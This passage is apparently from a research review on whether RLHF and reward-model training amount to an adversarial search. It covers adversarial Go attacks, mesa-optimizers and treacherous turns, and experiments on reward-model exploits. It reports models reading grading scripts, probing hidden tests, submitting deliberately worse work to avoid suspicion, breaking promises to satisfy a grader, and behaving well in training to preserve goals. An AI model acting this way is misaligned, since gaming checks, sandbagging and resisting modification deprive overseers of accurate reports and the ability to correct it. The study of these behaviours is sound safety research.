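KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of the program's training games from positions typical of the ring attack. The existing attacker then won none of its 50 games against one patched version. But Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against the patched program and brought its win rate back up to 47 percent.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) studied later versions of this defence and two other defences. One alternated attack and defence for nine rounds, and the other replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. None of these defences withstood newly trained attackers. The table combines their results with those of Wang and colleagues. The 27 percent figure comes from *Beyond the Board* (2024), FAR AI's plain-language account.

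| Defended program | KataGo-style search, visits per move | Games won by a new attacker |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring. People see little difference between them, but programs that had learned to stop one variation still lost to the next. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated "gift" attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason.

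The defences did make attacks harder. One new attacker won 81 percent of its games against the nine-round program at 512 visits but only 4 percent at 4,096. Defending against any fixed attack also took little compute. Over the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much as learning to stop them.

### How far Go resembles RLHF

The Go attacker had more information than an RLHF policy does. While searching for a move, it queried KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's reply. It is therefore a poor example of a "stupid" optimization process, although one attacker trained by Tseng and colleagues won 13 percent of its games without search.

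Its training also left it few alternatives to exploitation. A network that starts from random weights and has a seventh of KataGo's compute is unlikely to win by playing better Go. An RLHF policy, by contrast, starts as a useful model and can often raise its score by giving better responses. In the toy case, the early updates mostly improved the responses.

Developers also often use a KL penalty to keep an RLHF policy near its starting point, whereas nothing kept the Go attacker near sensible play. FAR AI describes the penalty as a way to choose how much optimization pressure to apply. But the Go attacker trained against a frozen victim, and many RLHF runs similarly keep the reward model fixed.

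An RLHF policy that rarely solves its training problems may still learn to earn high reward. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. The only reward came from process reward models, which score each step of a solution. The policies reached rewards above 0.9 while solving fewer than 4 percent of the problems. The starting model was useful, but correct solutions were probably too rare for training to reinforce.

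One of these reward models, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, had resisted a more sophisticated attack. Tiwari and colleagues used gradients to search for strings of tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. For another, smaller reward model, 100 tokens raised the average score from 0.24 to 0.95, but for the Qwen model the average fell from 0.66 to 0.44. The Qwen model scores a solution by its worst step, so extra tokens could not easily hide an error. Reinforcement learning could change the whole solution, and it produced answers with so little content that they avoided errors.

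### Can an adversary have no goals?

The main objection to the functional view is that "adversary" implies an ability to plan, which the update rule lacks. A human attacker can save an exploit until it matters most, behave well during an inspection, and prepare for a defence that doesn't exist yet. The update rule reinforces responses according to scores they have already received, so it can't trade a low score now for a later advantage.

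The difference between a search without goals and an opponent with goals matters most for tests that aren't used in training. A search without goals doesn't optimize against such a test, so a good result is informative unless the test shares the reward model's blind spots. An opponent with goals might recognize the test and behave differently during it.

One can also argue for a robust reward model without using the word "adversarial". *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the statistical review, treats reward hacking as decision-making with a misspecified model. It calls for a reward model that stays reliable in the parts of the output space that optimization will push the policy toward. This is also the conclusion of the four-step argument, and it doesn't imply an opponent who plans.

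Defenders of the functional view can answer that repeated training adapts to defences. New variations of the Go attack appeared because researchers retrained the attackers after each patch, not because the attackers foresaw it. FAR AI expects something similar in AI companies, which will be reluctant to discard an expensive model because it fails one check. They are more likely to adjust the training and try again until a model passes, which makes the check part of the selection and gives training several chances to produce a model that passes despite still having the flaw.

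This reply is convincing about adaptation, but it doesn't show that the policy can wait or hide. A policy that adapts through retraining always does so after the defence is in place, and each new exploit appears in its outputs, where people can correct it if they recognize it as bad. One of FAR AI's proposals relies on this. Developers would periodically return the main system to an earlier checkpoint and retrain it with the latest version of the overseer, the helper that supplies the training signal. The overseer would then only have to prevent the same exploit from working repeatedly, and a large difference between the old and new runs would point to an exploit in the old one. The Go results suggest that developers might need many such restarts, because close variations of a known attack kept working. An opponent with foresight could defeat the scheme by saving its exploit for the final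 run, but the update rule starts to reinforce an exploit as soon as the policy produces one that scores well.

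## The view that a policy becomes an adversary when it models its grader

The update rule can't hold an exploit back for later, but a policy might learn to do so. Some researchers therefore think that whether an RLHF run contains an adversary depends on what training has produced. A run could start without an adversary and end with one, even if the reward model and update rule stay the same. The policy would become an adversary by acquiring a model of its grader, meaning information that predicts how the grader will score its outputs and that the policy uses to choose them. The grader can be a learned reward model, a program that runs tests, or a person.

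### Searching a space that contains adversaries

The theoretical argument comes from *Embedded Agency*, in which Demski and Garrabrant point out that a large and rich enough search space is bound to contain some elements that carry out adversarial strategies. In RLHF, the space is the set of networks that training could produce by changing the policy's weights. The update rule favours networks whose responses score well. It doesn't search for adversaries specifically, but a network that modelled the scoring and optimised for a high score could do very well.

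Demski and Garrabrant call the original search process the base optimizer, and they call any search process that it finds a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" being the opposite of "meta"). They refer to Hubinger and colleagues' *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) for the details. In RLHF the base optimizer is the update rule. A mesa-optimizer, or learned optimizer, would be a policy that does significant work of its own to find things that score highly on some objective. The toy policy with three probabilities does no such work, but a large language model that compares several plans before it answers might.

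A learned optimizer's objective can differ from the base optimizer's. The learned objective has to help with the base objective in the cases that training checks, or training would not have kept it. It also has to simplify the problem, because there is no point in running the same search twice. Demski and Garrabrant therefore expect it to resemble a good heuristic. In their example, the base optimizer's objective is to make pizza, and the learned optimizer's may be to knead dough.

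A difference in objectives turns into a conflict if the learned optimizer becomes aware of the base optimizer. It might then do well in training only to avoid being changed, while looking for signs that training has ended and it can stop pretending. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this a treacherous turn. Demski and Garrabrant equate it with adversarial Goodhart, because something agentic in the search space has responded to the choice of proxy in a way that makes the proxy a bad one.

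They argue that weak optimization would not reveal such a failure, because an adversary would not want to start manipulating until testing is over, and because an adversary that comes from the system's own optimization doesn't exist until that optimization is powerful enough. They expect failures to appear in roughly this order as optimization increases: regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial. If they are right, we can infer little about later models from the absence of adversaries among the GPT-3-era policies that Gao and colleagues trained.

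Longer testing would not necessarily help. Demski and Garrabrant consider programs that should only ever print 1. Some programs of length L print 1 for a long time and then print 0, and the longest such delay grows faster with L than any computable function. So no computable rule for how long to test a program of a given length would catch every late failure. The average delay also grows this fast, because it is at least the longest delay divided by the number of programs, which grows only exponentially. But a single extreme program is enough to produce that average, so we can't infer from it how a typical program behaves, let alone a network trained by RLHF.

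The search argument has a similar weakness, because it shows that the space of networks contains adversaries but not that training will reach one. The same space contains networks that score well by giving good answers. Training also moves in small steps from what the policy already writes, so it would not reach an adversary unless a chain of rewarded steps led there.

### Getting reward without aiming at it

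A second difficulty is that rewarding a policy doesn't automatically give it the goal of getting reward. Safety researchers have argued over this since 2022. An update that reinforces a response strengthens the computation that produced it. If that computation was about explaining a proof clearly, the update strengthens clear explanation. It strengthens thoughts about the grader only if the policy had such thoughts and they contributed to the response. Training also selects for anything that always accompanies a high score as strongly as it selects for the score itself, which is how the CoinRun agent learned to run right.

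Evolution illustrates both sides of the argument. It selected for reproduction, but the people it produced don't have leaving as many descendants as possible as their main aim. *Embedded Agency* also uses it as a warning, because people are optimizers that evolution produced unintentionally, and some of them now understand evolution and even manipulate it.

The same critics argue that only an agent that aims at the grader's output has a reason to look for the grader's errors. Suppose a reward model overrates travel plans that list many museums. A policy that aims to give the traveller a good trip has no reason to exploit this error, even if it can predict it. If the policy instead aims for a high score, adding museums works as well as writing a better plan, and is probably easier.

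*Embedded Agency* draws a related distinction, which it credits to Daniel Dewey. An agent that tries to get a high output from a box that issues rewards has a motive to take control of the box. An observation-utility maximizer instead uses the box as it currently is to evaluate the predicted outcome of each plan. It has no such motive, because the current box gives a low value to plans for hacking it. But the box can still be wrong about other plans, and an agent that searches through enough of them for the one with the highest value will tend to find one that the box overrates. The critics accept this, and they object to any design that searches all possible plans for the highest-rated one.

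Proponents of the claim that reward doesn't create a goal of getting reward had in mind agents that learn about the world from scratch. In such agents, thoughts about reward would arise too late to become central. The proponents have since accepted that this part of the argument is weaker for language models, which are trained on text about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins. A language model can therefore have thoughts about its grader in the first batch of reinforcement learning, and updates can then reinforce them.

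Another reply is that reward is the optimization target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms, a view that the forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target* attributes to the writer Gwern. An algorithm that predicts future rewards and plans to maximize them aims at reward by design. But the original claim that reward is not the target was about policy-gradient methods such as PPO.

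People also disagree about what models' cheating shows. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study from OpenAI and the evaluation organization Apollo Research, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that marks difficult tests so that the test program skips them. The model could do this out of habit, without any general drive for reward. Even a model that writes about wanting a high reward may just be using "reward" to mean doing well, or repeating what it has read about AI systems.

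A clearer sign would be a model that gives up the task to get the reward. Højmark and colleagues show one case. A user asked for an odd number, but metadata in the prompt revealed that the grader rewarded even ones. A version of OpenAI's o3 explicitly set the request aside to satisfy the grader, which was a simple rule, not a learned reward model. The researchers selected the transcript as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common the behaviour is.

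### How much a policy can know

A policy's knowledge of its grader can range from nothing to detailed predictions of its mistakes. It helps to separate three levels:

| Knowledge | Example | What the policy can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| None | Past updates have made long answers more probable | Repeat habits that scored well |
| General | The policy can tell that tests will probably check its code, or that graders tend to like confident answers | Adapt to a likely grader, and often guess wrong |
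| Specific errors | The policy can tell which of its possible answers this grader will overrate | Pick the errors that serve a goal |

Manheim and Garrabrant's definitions require different levels of knowledge from the agent. The definition of cobra effects doesn't explicitly require any, and general knowledge can be enough for adversarial misalignment. The Campbell model and Manheim's later category of adversarial optimization require knowledge of specific errors. In the Campbell model, the agent's metric, G_A · X, contains the regulator's error X.

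We can also use the Campbell model to measure how much partial knowledge helps the agent. Suppose the agent can't see X but has a normally distributed estimate of it with correlation ρ to X. The agent keeps the states in which G_A and the estimate have the same sign. As in the earlier example, all variables are standard normal, and the regulator then keeps the remaining states with M_R ≥ 2.

| Correlation ρ between the estimate and the error | Average G_A after both selections |
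|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 0.74 |

An agent with no information about the error gains nothing, however strong its goal. If its information has a correlation of only 0.5 with the error, it gets more than half of the largest possible gain. A vague idea of what graders like may therefore help a policy long before it can predict a particular reward model's scores.

Knowledge of the grader without a goal isn't enough to make a policy an adversary either. A policy that could predict every error of its reward model might use this knowledge to avoid overrated answers, or to report them when a developer asks. If its goal is the same as the developer's, it doesn't meet the definition of an adversary.

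Højmark and colleagues distinguish a terminal reward-seeker, which has the grader's approval as its final goal, from an instrumental reward-seeker, which pursues approval to protect some other objective, for instance by avoiding modification. In the Goodhart taxonomy, a terminal reward-seeker is like the agent in a cobra effect, whose goal now includes the metric M_R. An instrumental reward-seeker is closer to the agent in adversarial misalignment, which uses the metric to advance a separate goal G_A. The two may behave identically while a grader is present.

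### Models that reason about being graded

There is now plenty of evidence that language models know in general that they are graded. Much of it comes from their chains of thought, the text that a reasoning model writes before its answer. In March 2026 Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI published *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, which follows o3 through a part of its reinforcement learning that aimed only at capabilities and came before any safety training. The paper doesn't specify whether learned models or programs graded the training tasks.

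Metagaming here means reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the story of the task. In one scenario, the model had to decide whether to falsify a log, and it wrote about whether the scoring would check for certain keywords. Metagaming increased over the training run on both alignment tests and hard engineering tasks. On the alignment tests, the share of responses in which the model wrote that it was in such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 percent, although the run included no alignment training. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the rise, because metagaming also increased in the log scenario, where reasoning length stayed roughly constant.

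Two results suggest that this knowledge was general. In a scenario about a survey, the model considered a growing range of ideas about what the grader might reward, which we would not expect if it could predict the answer. It also mixed up "evaluation" and "training environment" in a single piece of reasoning. The researchers deliberately count mistaken beliefs about the grader as metagaming.

More metagaming didn't reliably come with worse behaviour. In the survey scenario, the rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it had started, and successful reward hacking stayed very low across the training tasks. The policy reasoned more about its grader but made little visible use of that reasoning against the grader.

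Incentives did affect the reasoning. In another scenario, the researchers told the model that it was in an evaluation and that scoring above a threshold would block its deployment. Reasoning about being in an evaluation increased over training. In a second version, scoring below the threshold would block deployment, and this reasoning did not increase. The model was told it was being tested in both versions, so the difference came from the incentive to score badly.

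Later training, including safety training, had mixed effects. The table compares the end of the capabilities run with the o3 that OpenAI deployed.

| Scenario | Metagaming, end of capabilities run | Metagaming, deployed o3 | Misaligned actions, end of capabilities run | Misaligned actions, deployed o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Scoring badly to avoid a penalty | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |

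The model may have improved in the log scenario because it learned to behave well for good reasons, or because it learned to keep its thoughts about the grader out of its written reasoning. OpenAI could not yet tell which. Metagaming was rare in ordinary use, and manual review confirmed it in about 0.03 percent of the assistant's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic.

Some of this reasoning may never appear in writing. According to a summary by Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic used a monitor that reads Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity and found signs of awareness of a grader in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. They don't specify whether the grader was a program or a learned model.

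A model can think about the update rule as well as the grader. Højmark and Newman (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* that, during standard behavioural tests, the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned that training might reinforce whatever it did now and make similar actions more likely later. It took this into account when deciding how to act. Some of the scenarios didn't mention training or future models, and the researchers hadn't tried to elicit the behaviour. The reasoning was about training in general, including supervised fine-tuning, and not about a particular program or reward model.

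This is more than general knowledge of being graded, because the model considers how its present behaviour will affect its future goals. A policy reasoning this way could behave well in training so that training does not change its goals, which is the first half of a treacherous turn. In the examples that Højmark and Newman collected, however, GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals that it thought its developers wanted. Such a policy has foresight and perhaps a goal, but not the opposing goal that adversarial Goodhart requires. Højmark and Newman warn that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals, and they guess that it grew out of metagaming and reward-seeking during reinforcement learning.

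### Models that find out what a particular grader accepts

A model can most easily learn a specific grader's errors when the grader is a program, because it can read the program if it has access to the right files. Højmark and colleagues report that early and late versions of o3, taken from the same capabilities runs, searched for or opened grading scripts in up to a third of samples on the tests most likely to provoke this. In one case, a model found a file called grader.py that checked for a certain pattern in the code, and inserted the pattern although it had nothing to do with the task.

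A model that can't read the grader may still be able to probe it. The evaluation organization METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on tasks with hidden test programs. According to Højmark and colleagues, the model's intermediate submissions contained exploits that revealed information about the hidden tests. Its rate of detected cheating was the highest METR had recorded for any public model with that test set-up. This resembles a query-based black-box attack, except that the policy makes the queries itself instead of leaving the search to an update rule.

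Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos describes a model that gained unauthorized access to the correct labels for a task, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The model considered how a possible second judge would react and gave up part of its score to avoid suspicion, a trade that an update rule can't make. It didn't need to predict the errors of a learned grader, though, because the labels were fixed answers.

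Højmark and colleagues also cite 2025 studies in which models that had learned to cheat openly on their training tasks behaved worse on unrelated prompts. This suggests that learning to exploit a grader can change a model's behavior beyond the tasks it was trained on. OpenAI looked for similar effects in the o3 run, where successful cheating was rare, and found none on the tests it used.

Learned reward models are harder for a policy to find out about. Their errors aren't written down in a file, and standard RLHF doesn't show the policy its scores. The closest case that Højmark and colleagues discuss is a 2025 study by Marks and colleagues. They trained models on documents about what reward models score highly, and the models then behaved accordingly. The study shows that a policy can act on information about learned reward models, but it doesn't show that RLHF would have taught the policy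 that information, because the researchers supplied it.

### Changing what a policy believes about its grader

A simple test of whether a policy uses a model of its grader is to tell it something different about the grader and see whether its outputs change accordingly. A policy that uses such a model should change its behaviour at once, while one that has only habits should keep them at least until it is trained on new scores.

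The easiest way to tell a policy about its grader is to put the information in the prompt. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes an experiment in which the prompt warned that a human would review the response. A model late in its reinforcement learning still sometimes gamed the task, often after reasoning that the threat of review was a bluff. So a model may ignore the warning because it doesn't believe it, while still using a model of its grader. Højmark and colleagues also found the opposite problem, in which some models recognized a stated conflict between the grader and the user as a test and sided with the user because they thought the real grader would reward that.

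Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the model's beliefs by fine-tuning it on synthetic documents, such as news articles, memos and style guides, that described what a grader rewarded. The documents didn't describe how AI models behave, because the model could have copied that behaviour without trying to satisfy the grader.

Changing only the model's beliefs about the grader gave misleading results. For example, the researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents saying that EU law favored a certain coding style. The model inferred that the leadership preferred that style too. Similarly, a model might adopt whatever the grader prefers because it infers that users want it.

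The solution was to give the grader and another party opposite preferences. One copy of the model learned that the grader prefers a behaviour f and the other party prefers its opposite, and a second copy learned the reverse. With R for how often a copy shows f, the measure is

Δ = logit R(grader wants f, other doesn't) − logit R(other wants f, grader doesn't),

where logit p is log(p / (1 − p)). A positive Δ means that the model sides with the grader more than with the other party.

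Δ measures the grader's influence on the behaviour relative to the other party's. Suppose the grader's preference shifts the log-odds of the behaviour by g in the preferred direction, and the other party's preference shifts them by d. The two copies then differ by (g − d) − (d − g), so Δ equals 2(g − d). A model that both parties influence strongly and equally would therefore score zero, the same as a model that neither influences.

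To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The test mostly identified the right party. On short Python tasks, the version trained to please the grader favoured the grader over users by 81 points. But the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. The researchers think its training was too weak to overcome the original model's preference for the grader.

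They then applied the test to four checkpoints (saved versions) of o3 from its capabilities run. The grader in the documents was an automated code grader, the kind developers use for tasks with checkable answers. The first preferences tested were neutral matters of style, such as single or double quotation marks. The grader's influence relative to users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law increased during training, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks. The differences in influence among these other parties changed comparatively little. On two of the four main sets of tasks, though, the increase was smaller and the evidence for it was mixed.

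In a second experiment, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it could complete the task only by breaking the promise. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Gap | Δ |
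|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 4.2 |

Before the fine-tuning, the late checkpoint broke its promise about as often as it did when it believed the grader rewards completion. Most of the effect therefore came from the other belief, which made a usually dishonest model mostly honest. On a test where models could falsify a log, the gap was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

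Models that had learned to cheat on tests were also more sensitive to the grader. For one style preference, training to cheat raised the average gap in the grader's favour from 33 points to 86 in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

The non-causal cobra effect requires an agent that has adopted the metric as part of its goal. The late o3 checkpoint behaved in these tests as if it had, because its behaviour followed its beliefs about what the grader rewards. It could also have been seeking approval for some further purpose, and the test can't distinguish between the two. The trend over training also doesn't show which training pressures caused it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring such pressures, so that researchers can compare explanations for why a trait becomes more common.

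For RLHF, the test would have to use beliefs about a learned reward model. Developers could take a policy at the end of a run and teach one copy that the reward model overrates flattering answers and that users prefer answers without flattery. They could teach another copy that the reward model underrates flattering answers and that users prefer them. If both copies flattered equally often, habit would be the simplest explanation. If the first copy flattered more often, the policy would be using beliefs about its grader to choose its answers.

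Even a large difference would not show that the policy had discovered real errors by itself. To test for this, developers could ask the original policy to predict the reward model's scores for new responses, including some that the reward model overrates, and then interfere with the information behind those predictions. Anthropic has done something similar with Claude Fable 5. According to Højmark and colleagues, the model represented easily hackable training environments differently from others, and suppressing its internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward. This is evidence that the policy used a model of its grader to earn reward, but not that it predicted the errors of a learned reward model.

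## Whether trained policies land on adversarial examples

Few experiments have tested what a policy believes about its grader, but many have examined what training against a grader produces. These experiments leave little doubt that reward models have adversarial examples, in the broad sense of bad responses that get high scores. It is less clear that ordinary RLHF trains policies to produce them. In the most successful attacks, researchers changed either the training objective or the set of responses that training could reach. Comparisons with ordinary runs show how much each change mattered.

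### The usual algorithm with a different objective

Bukharin and colleagues call their attack Adv-RM. It trains a policy to find responses that one reward model scores highly and another scores very low. The attacking policy starts as an ordinary chat model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The update rule is RLOO, a policy-gradient method whose baseline is the average score of the other responses to the same prompt. Only the reward is unusual:

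reward(y) = R₁(y) − w · R₂(y) if R₁(y) > T,

reward(y) = R₁(y) − C otherwise.

R₁ and R₂ are the standardized scores from the target and the second reward model. T is the target's average score for the starting policy's responses to the prompt, and C is a constant large enough to make the second case always worse. The weight w is between 8 and 12, so the objective is mostly to lower the second model's score, while the target's score only has to stay above T.

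The attacks targeted three reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench, a standard benchmark. Four people compared pairs of responses without knowing which method had produced each one. An attack succeeded if the targeted model gave the higher score to the response that people judged worse. The comparison was ordinary RLHF, run for three times as many steps as gave the best results.

| Target | Adv-RM success | Ordinary RLHF, run too long | A weakness that Adv-RM found |
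|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 20% | Answers that repeat the prompt |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 24% | Gibberish in the middle of a long answer |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 18% | Answers without punctuation |

The responses from the ordinary runs were often good apart from quirks such as excessive formatting. A success rate of about 20 percent may not indicate exploitation, because a noisy reward model also ranks some ordinary pairs in the wrong order. In a synthetic test with a reward model as the gold standard, the ordinary run met the stricter criterion on 1.3 percent of prompts, while Adv-RM met it on all of them. Chance would produce about 1.3 percent if the proxy and gold scores were unrelated, since half of all responses have an above-average proxy score and 2.5 percent of those would fall below the gold cut-off.

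The usual update rule can therefore find severe errors in very large reward models, even with a fairly small policy. Ordinary RLHF mostly missed these errors because it trains the policy to get the highest score, which a good response may have, whereas Adv-RM trains it to produce terrible responses that score above average. When Bukharin and colleagues made a small change to Adv-RM's objective, giving the two reward models equal weight, the success rate on the training prompts fell from 93 to 16 percent.

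This counts against the view that training is always adversarial. Both runs used the same kind of network and algorithm, but only one behaved much like an attack. Defenders of that view can reply that ordinary RLHF is a weak attack, and the retraining results partly support them. The researchers added about 1,000 of the adversarial responses to the reward model's training data, pairing each with a better response from the starting policy. After two rounds, Adv-RM no longer worked, and ordinary RLHF against the retrained reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as before.

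Removing the errors that Adv-RM found made RLHF more stable, so RLHF probably reaches at least some of them. But part of the benefit may come from showing the reward model bad responses of any kind. A simpler method, which uses replies to other prompts as the bad responses, also made RLHF more stable, though less so. The improvement barely showed in RewardBench scores, which were 84.0 for the model retrained with Adv-RM and 83.3 for a conventional one.

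### The usual objective with different responses

Zhang and colleagues kept the ordinary objective but altered the responses before the reward model scored them. They trained a policy with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to each prompt and compares each score with the group's average. The reward was the reward model's score, without a KL penalty. A fixed code replaced each token the policy wrote with another token, so an ordinary answer reached the reward model as gibberish.

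The target was an 8-billion-parameter reward model that ranked first on RewardBench 2. With a random code, the scrambled responses averaged −18.2 before training, and 1.1 percent outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. After training, they averaged 43.8, and all 800 test responses outscored GPT-5's answers, which averaged 17.5. Sequences of random tokens averaged −3.4 and never outscored GPT-5's answers. The reward model doesn't give high scores to gibberish in general, so training had to find particular patterns that score highly.

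Because the code was random, the policy could hardly have found these examples by using what it had read about graders. It had to learn which tokens to write from the scores. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a search can find extreme adversarial examples without prior knowledge of what the grader rewards. It is weaker evidence about RLHF, where the policy's words reach the reward model unchanged and the starting policy almost never writes strings like these.

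### What a KL penalty keeps out of reach

Kwa and colleagues provide a way to work out how far such strings are from an ordinary policy. They show that when proxy scores are heavy-tailed, a policy can reach a huge score with almost no KL divergence. If the scores are light-tailed, a limited KL divergence allows only a limited gain, which shrinks to zero as the divergence does.

To find out which case applies, they examined two open reward models, Starling, with 7 billion parameters, and a smaller one with 1.4 billion. Starling's scores for 16,000 responses from the chat model Llama 2 7B were roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed. The smaller model's scores for random tokens were also roughly normal, but Starling's were harder to classify.

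Sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so Kwa and colleagues also searched for high-scoring inputs directly. They used Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, which picks promising token replacements using gradients. It is a faster version of a method attackers use to find strings that defeat a chatbot's safety training. The best input they found scored 2.24 on the Starling reward model, compared with 0.33 for the chat model's usual responses. But the chat model's log-probability for that input was about −1,340, or about −10 per token over 133 tokens, which is close to what random tokens would have.

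Suppose a policy gives this input 1 percent of the time and otherwise behaves like the starting policy. Its KL divergence is about

0.01 × (log 0.01 + 1,339.7) = 13.35 nats,

and its average score rises by only 0.01 × (2.24 − 0.33) = 0.019. (Kwa and colleagues print 0.026, which doesn't follow from their own figures.) For the same 13.35 nats, best-of-n could pick the best of about 1.7 million ordinary responses.

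A direct search can reach this input because it isn't penalized for improbability, whereas a KL-limited policy is penalized for every nat of divergence from the starting policy. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty with coefficient λ gives a rule of thumb for when such a response starts to dominate the trained policy's output. If the starting policy gives the response with probability e^(−L), and the response scores D points above the average, λ must be below D/L.

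| Response | Extra score D | Cost L in nats | Takes over when λ is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed response in the toy case | 9.5 | 6.9 | 1.4 |
| Best input from the direct search | 1.9 | 1,340 | 0.0014 |
| Zhang and colleagues' gibberish, at an assumed 1 nat per token | 26 | 2,048 | 0.013 |

(For the gibberish, D is measured from GPT-5's average score.) As λ fell, the policy would come to favor ordinary responses with unusually high scores long before it favored the input found by direct search. Even without the penalty, such inputs would be hard to reach, because the policy would need a chain of intermediate responses, each scoring better than the last. In Zhang and colleagues' code, the policy produced gibberish from the start.

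Light tails in two reward models from 2024 or earlier don't guarantee light tails in others, and Kwa and colleagues note that a stronger search might have found higher scores. They also used PPO to train a 1-billion-parameter policy on a reward with an added heavy-tailed error based on how often the word "the" appeared. Partway through training, the policy wrote readable text that overused "the". Later it wrote "the" over and over, and the proxy score passed a billion, although the software was adjusting the KL penalty throughout. An error that can grow through such small steps is much easier to reach than an isolated string.

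### A judge that accepted "Solution"

Short exploits can require little KL divergence. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) report finding some by accident while training a policy on reasoning problems, with the language model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. The judge received the problem, a reference answer and the policy's response, and evaluated whether the response matched the reference.

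As the run collapsed, responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and the KL divergence rose sharply. The policy wrote little more than "Solution", "Thought process:" or "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge consistently marked these openers correct.

The openers are adversarial examples under the error definition and the broad version of the search definition, but not under the intent definition, because nobody was trying to fool the judge.

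Zhao and colleagues didn't test whether the policy had a model of the judge, but the collapse doesn't require one. Solutions often begin with phrases like these. If the policy occasionally stopped right after such a phrase and the judge accepted it, the update rule would make stopping there more likely. The same few words also work on every problem, whereas learning to solve one problem helps less with the next.

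This is the clearest case of ordinary training, with no attack objective and no code, producing an extreme adversarial example. But it involved a prompted language model rather than a reward model trained on human comparisons.

### Four tests of a high-scoring bad response

Testing a policy's responses cannot settle whether the search itself is the adversary or no adversary is involved, because both views predict the same responses. Such tests can, however, provide evidence on whether the policy used knowledge of its grader.

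| Test | If selection on scores is enough | If the policy uses knowledge of its grader |
|---|---|---|
| Did the starting policy already write it? | Yes, or something close to it | Not necessarily, if the policy can work out what will score well |
| Does best-of-n find it? | Yes, if the starting policy writes it often enough | Perhaps not |
| Does it fool other graders? | Only if they share the error | Often, if the knowledge is about graders in general |
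| Does it survive rewording? | Only if the error doesn't depend on exact tokens | Usually, because the policy can apply the same idea in other words |

None of these tests is decisive alone. For example, a long run of reinforcement learning can move a policy far from its starting point in small steps, so a response that best-of-n would never find is not proof of knowledge.

### What the starting policy already wrote

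Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested whether they could predict the first exploit before training. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on mathematics problems with GRPO, using seven language models as judges. They studied 14 kinds of empty answer, such as a lone curly bracket, "Thought process:" or a bare claim that the answer is correct.

For each kind, they measured how often the starting policy wrote it and how often the judge accepted it. Multiplying the two rates by the 256 responses in each training step gives the expected number of rewarded responses of that kind per step, which they call exposure.

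At natural rates, the policy found none of the exploits in 300 steps. Only 19 of the original model's 174,760 responses were empty answers of any of the 14 kinds. Even if a judge accepted all of them, they would earn about 0.03 rewards per step. In the runs where an exploit became common, it had first been rewarded between 234 and 804 times. At 0.03 rewards per step, reaching 300 would take about 10,000 steps.

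The researchers therefore raised the rates by mixing the empty answers into an earlier round of fine-tuning. In 12 of the 33 main runs that followed, the policy came to exploit at least one kind of answer. The first kind it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest acceptance rate in only six and the highest starting rate in only two.

Six further runs sharpened the contrast by planting only two kinds of answer. Exposure predicted the winner in all six. In four of them, the judge accepted the winning answer less often than the losing one. In one pairing, the judge accepted the winner 61 percent of the time and the loser 90 percent, but the starting policy wrote the winner several times as often.

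These policies first moved towards answers that they already wrote and the judge often accepted, as a simple search would. A policy with information about which answer the judge was most likely to accept should have preferred that answer. In some runs, an answer with a higher acceptance rate took over later, but this doesn't require information about the judge either. Once the first exploit makes up most of a group, the group's average score rises to match it, and only an answer that the judge accepts more often still scores above average.

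All the exploitation happened on hard problems. GRPO divides each score's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation, so an accepted response counts for more when acceptance is rare. With a group of eight and an acceptance rate of q, its weight is

√( 7(1 − q) / 8q ),

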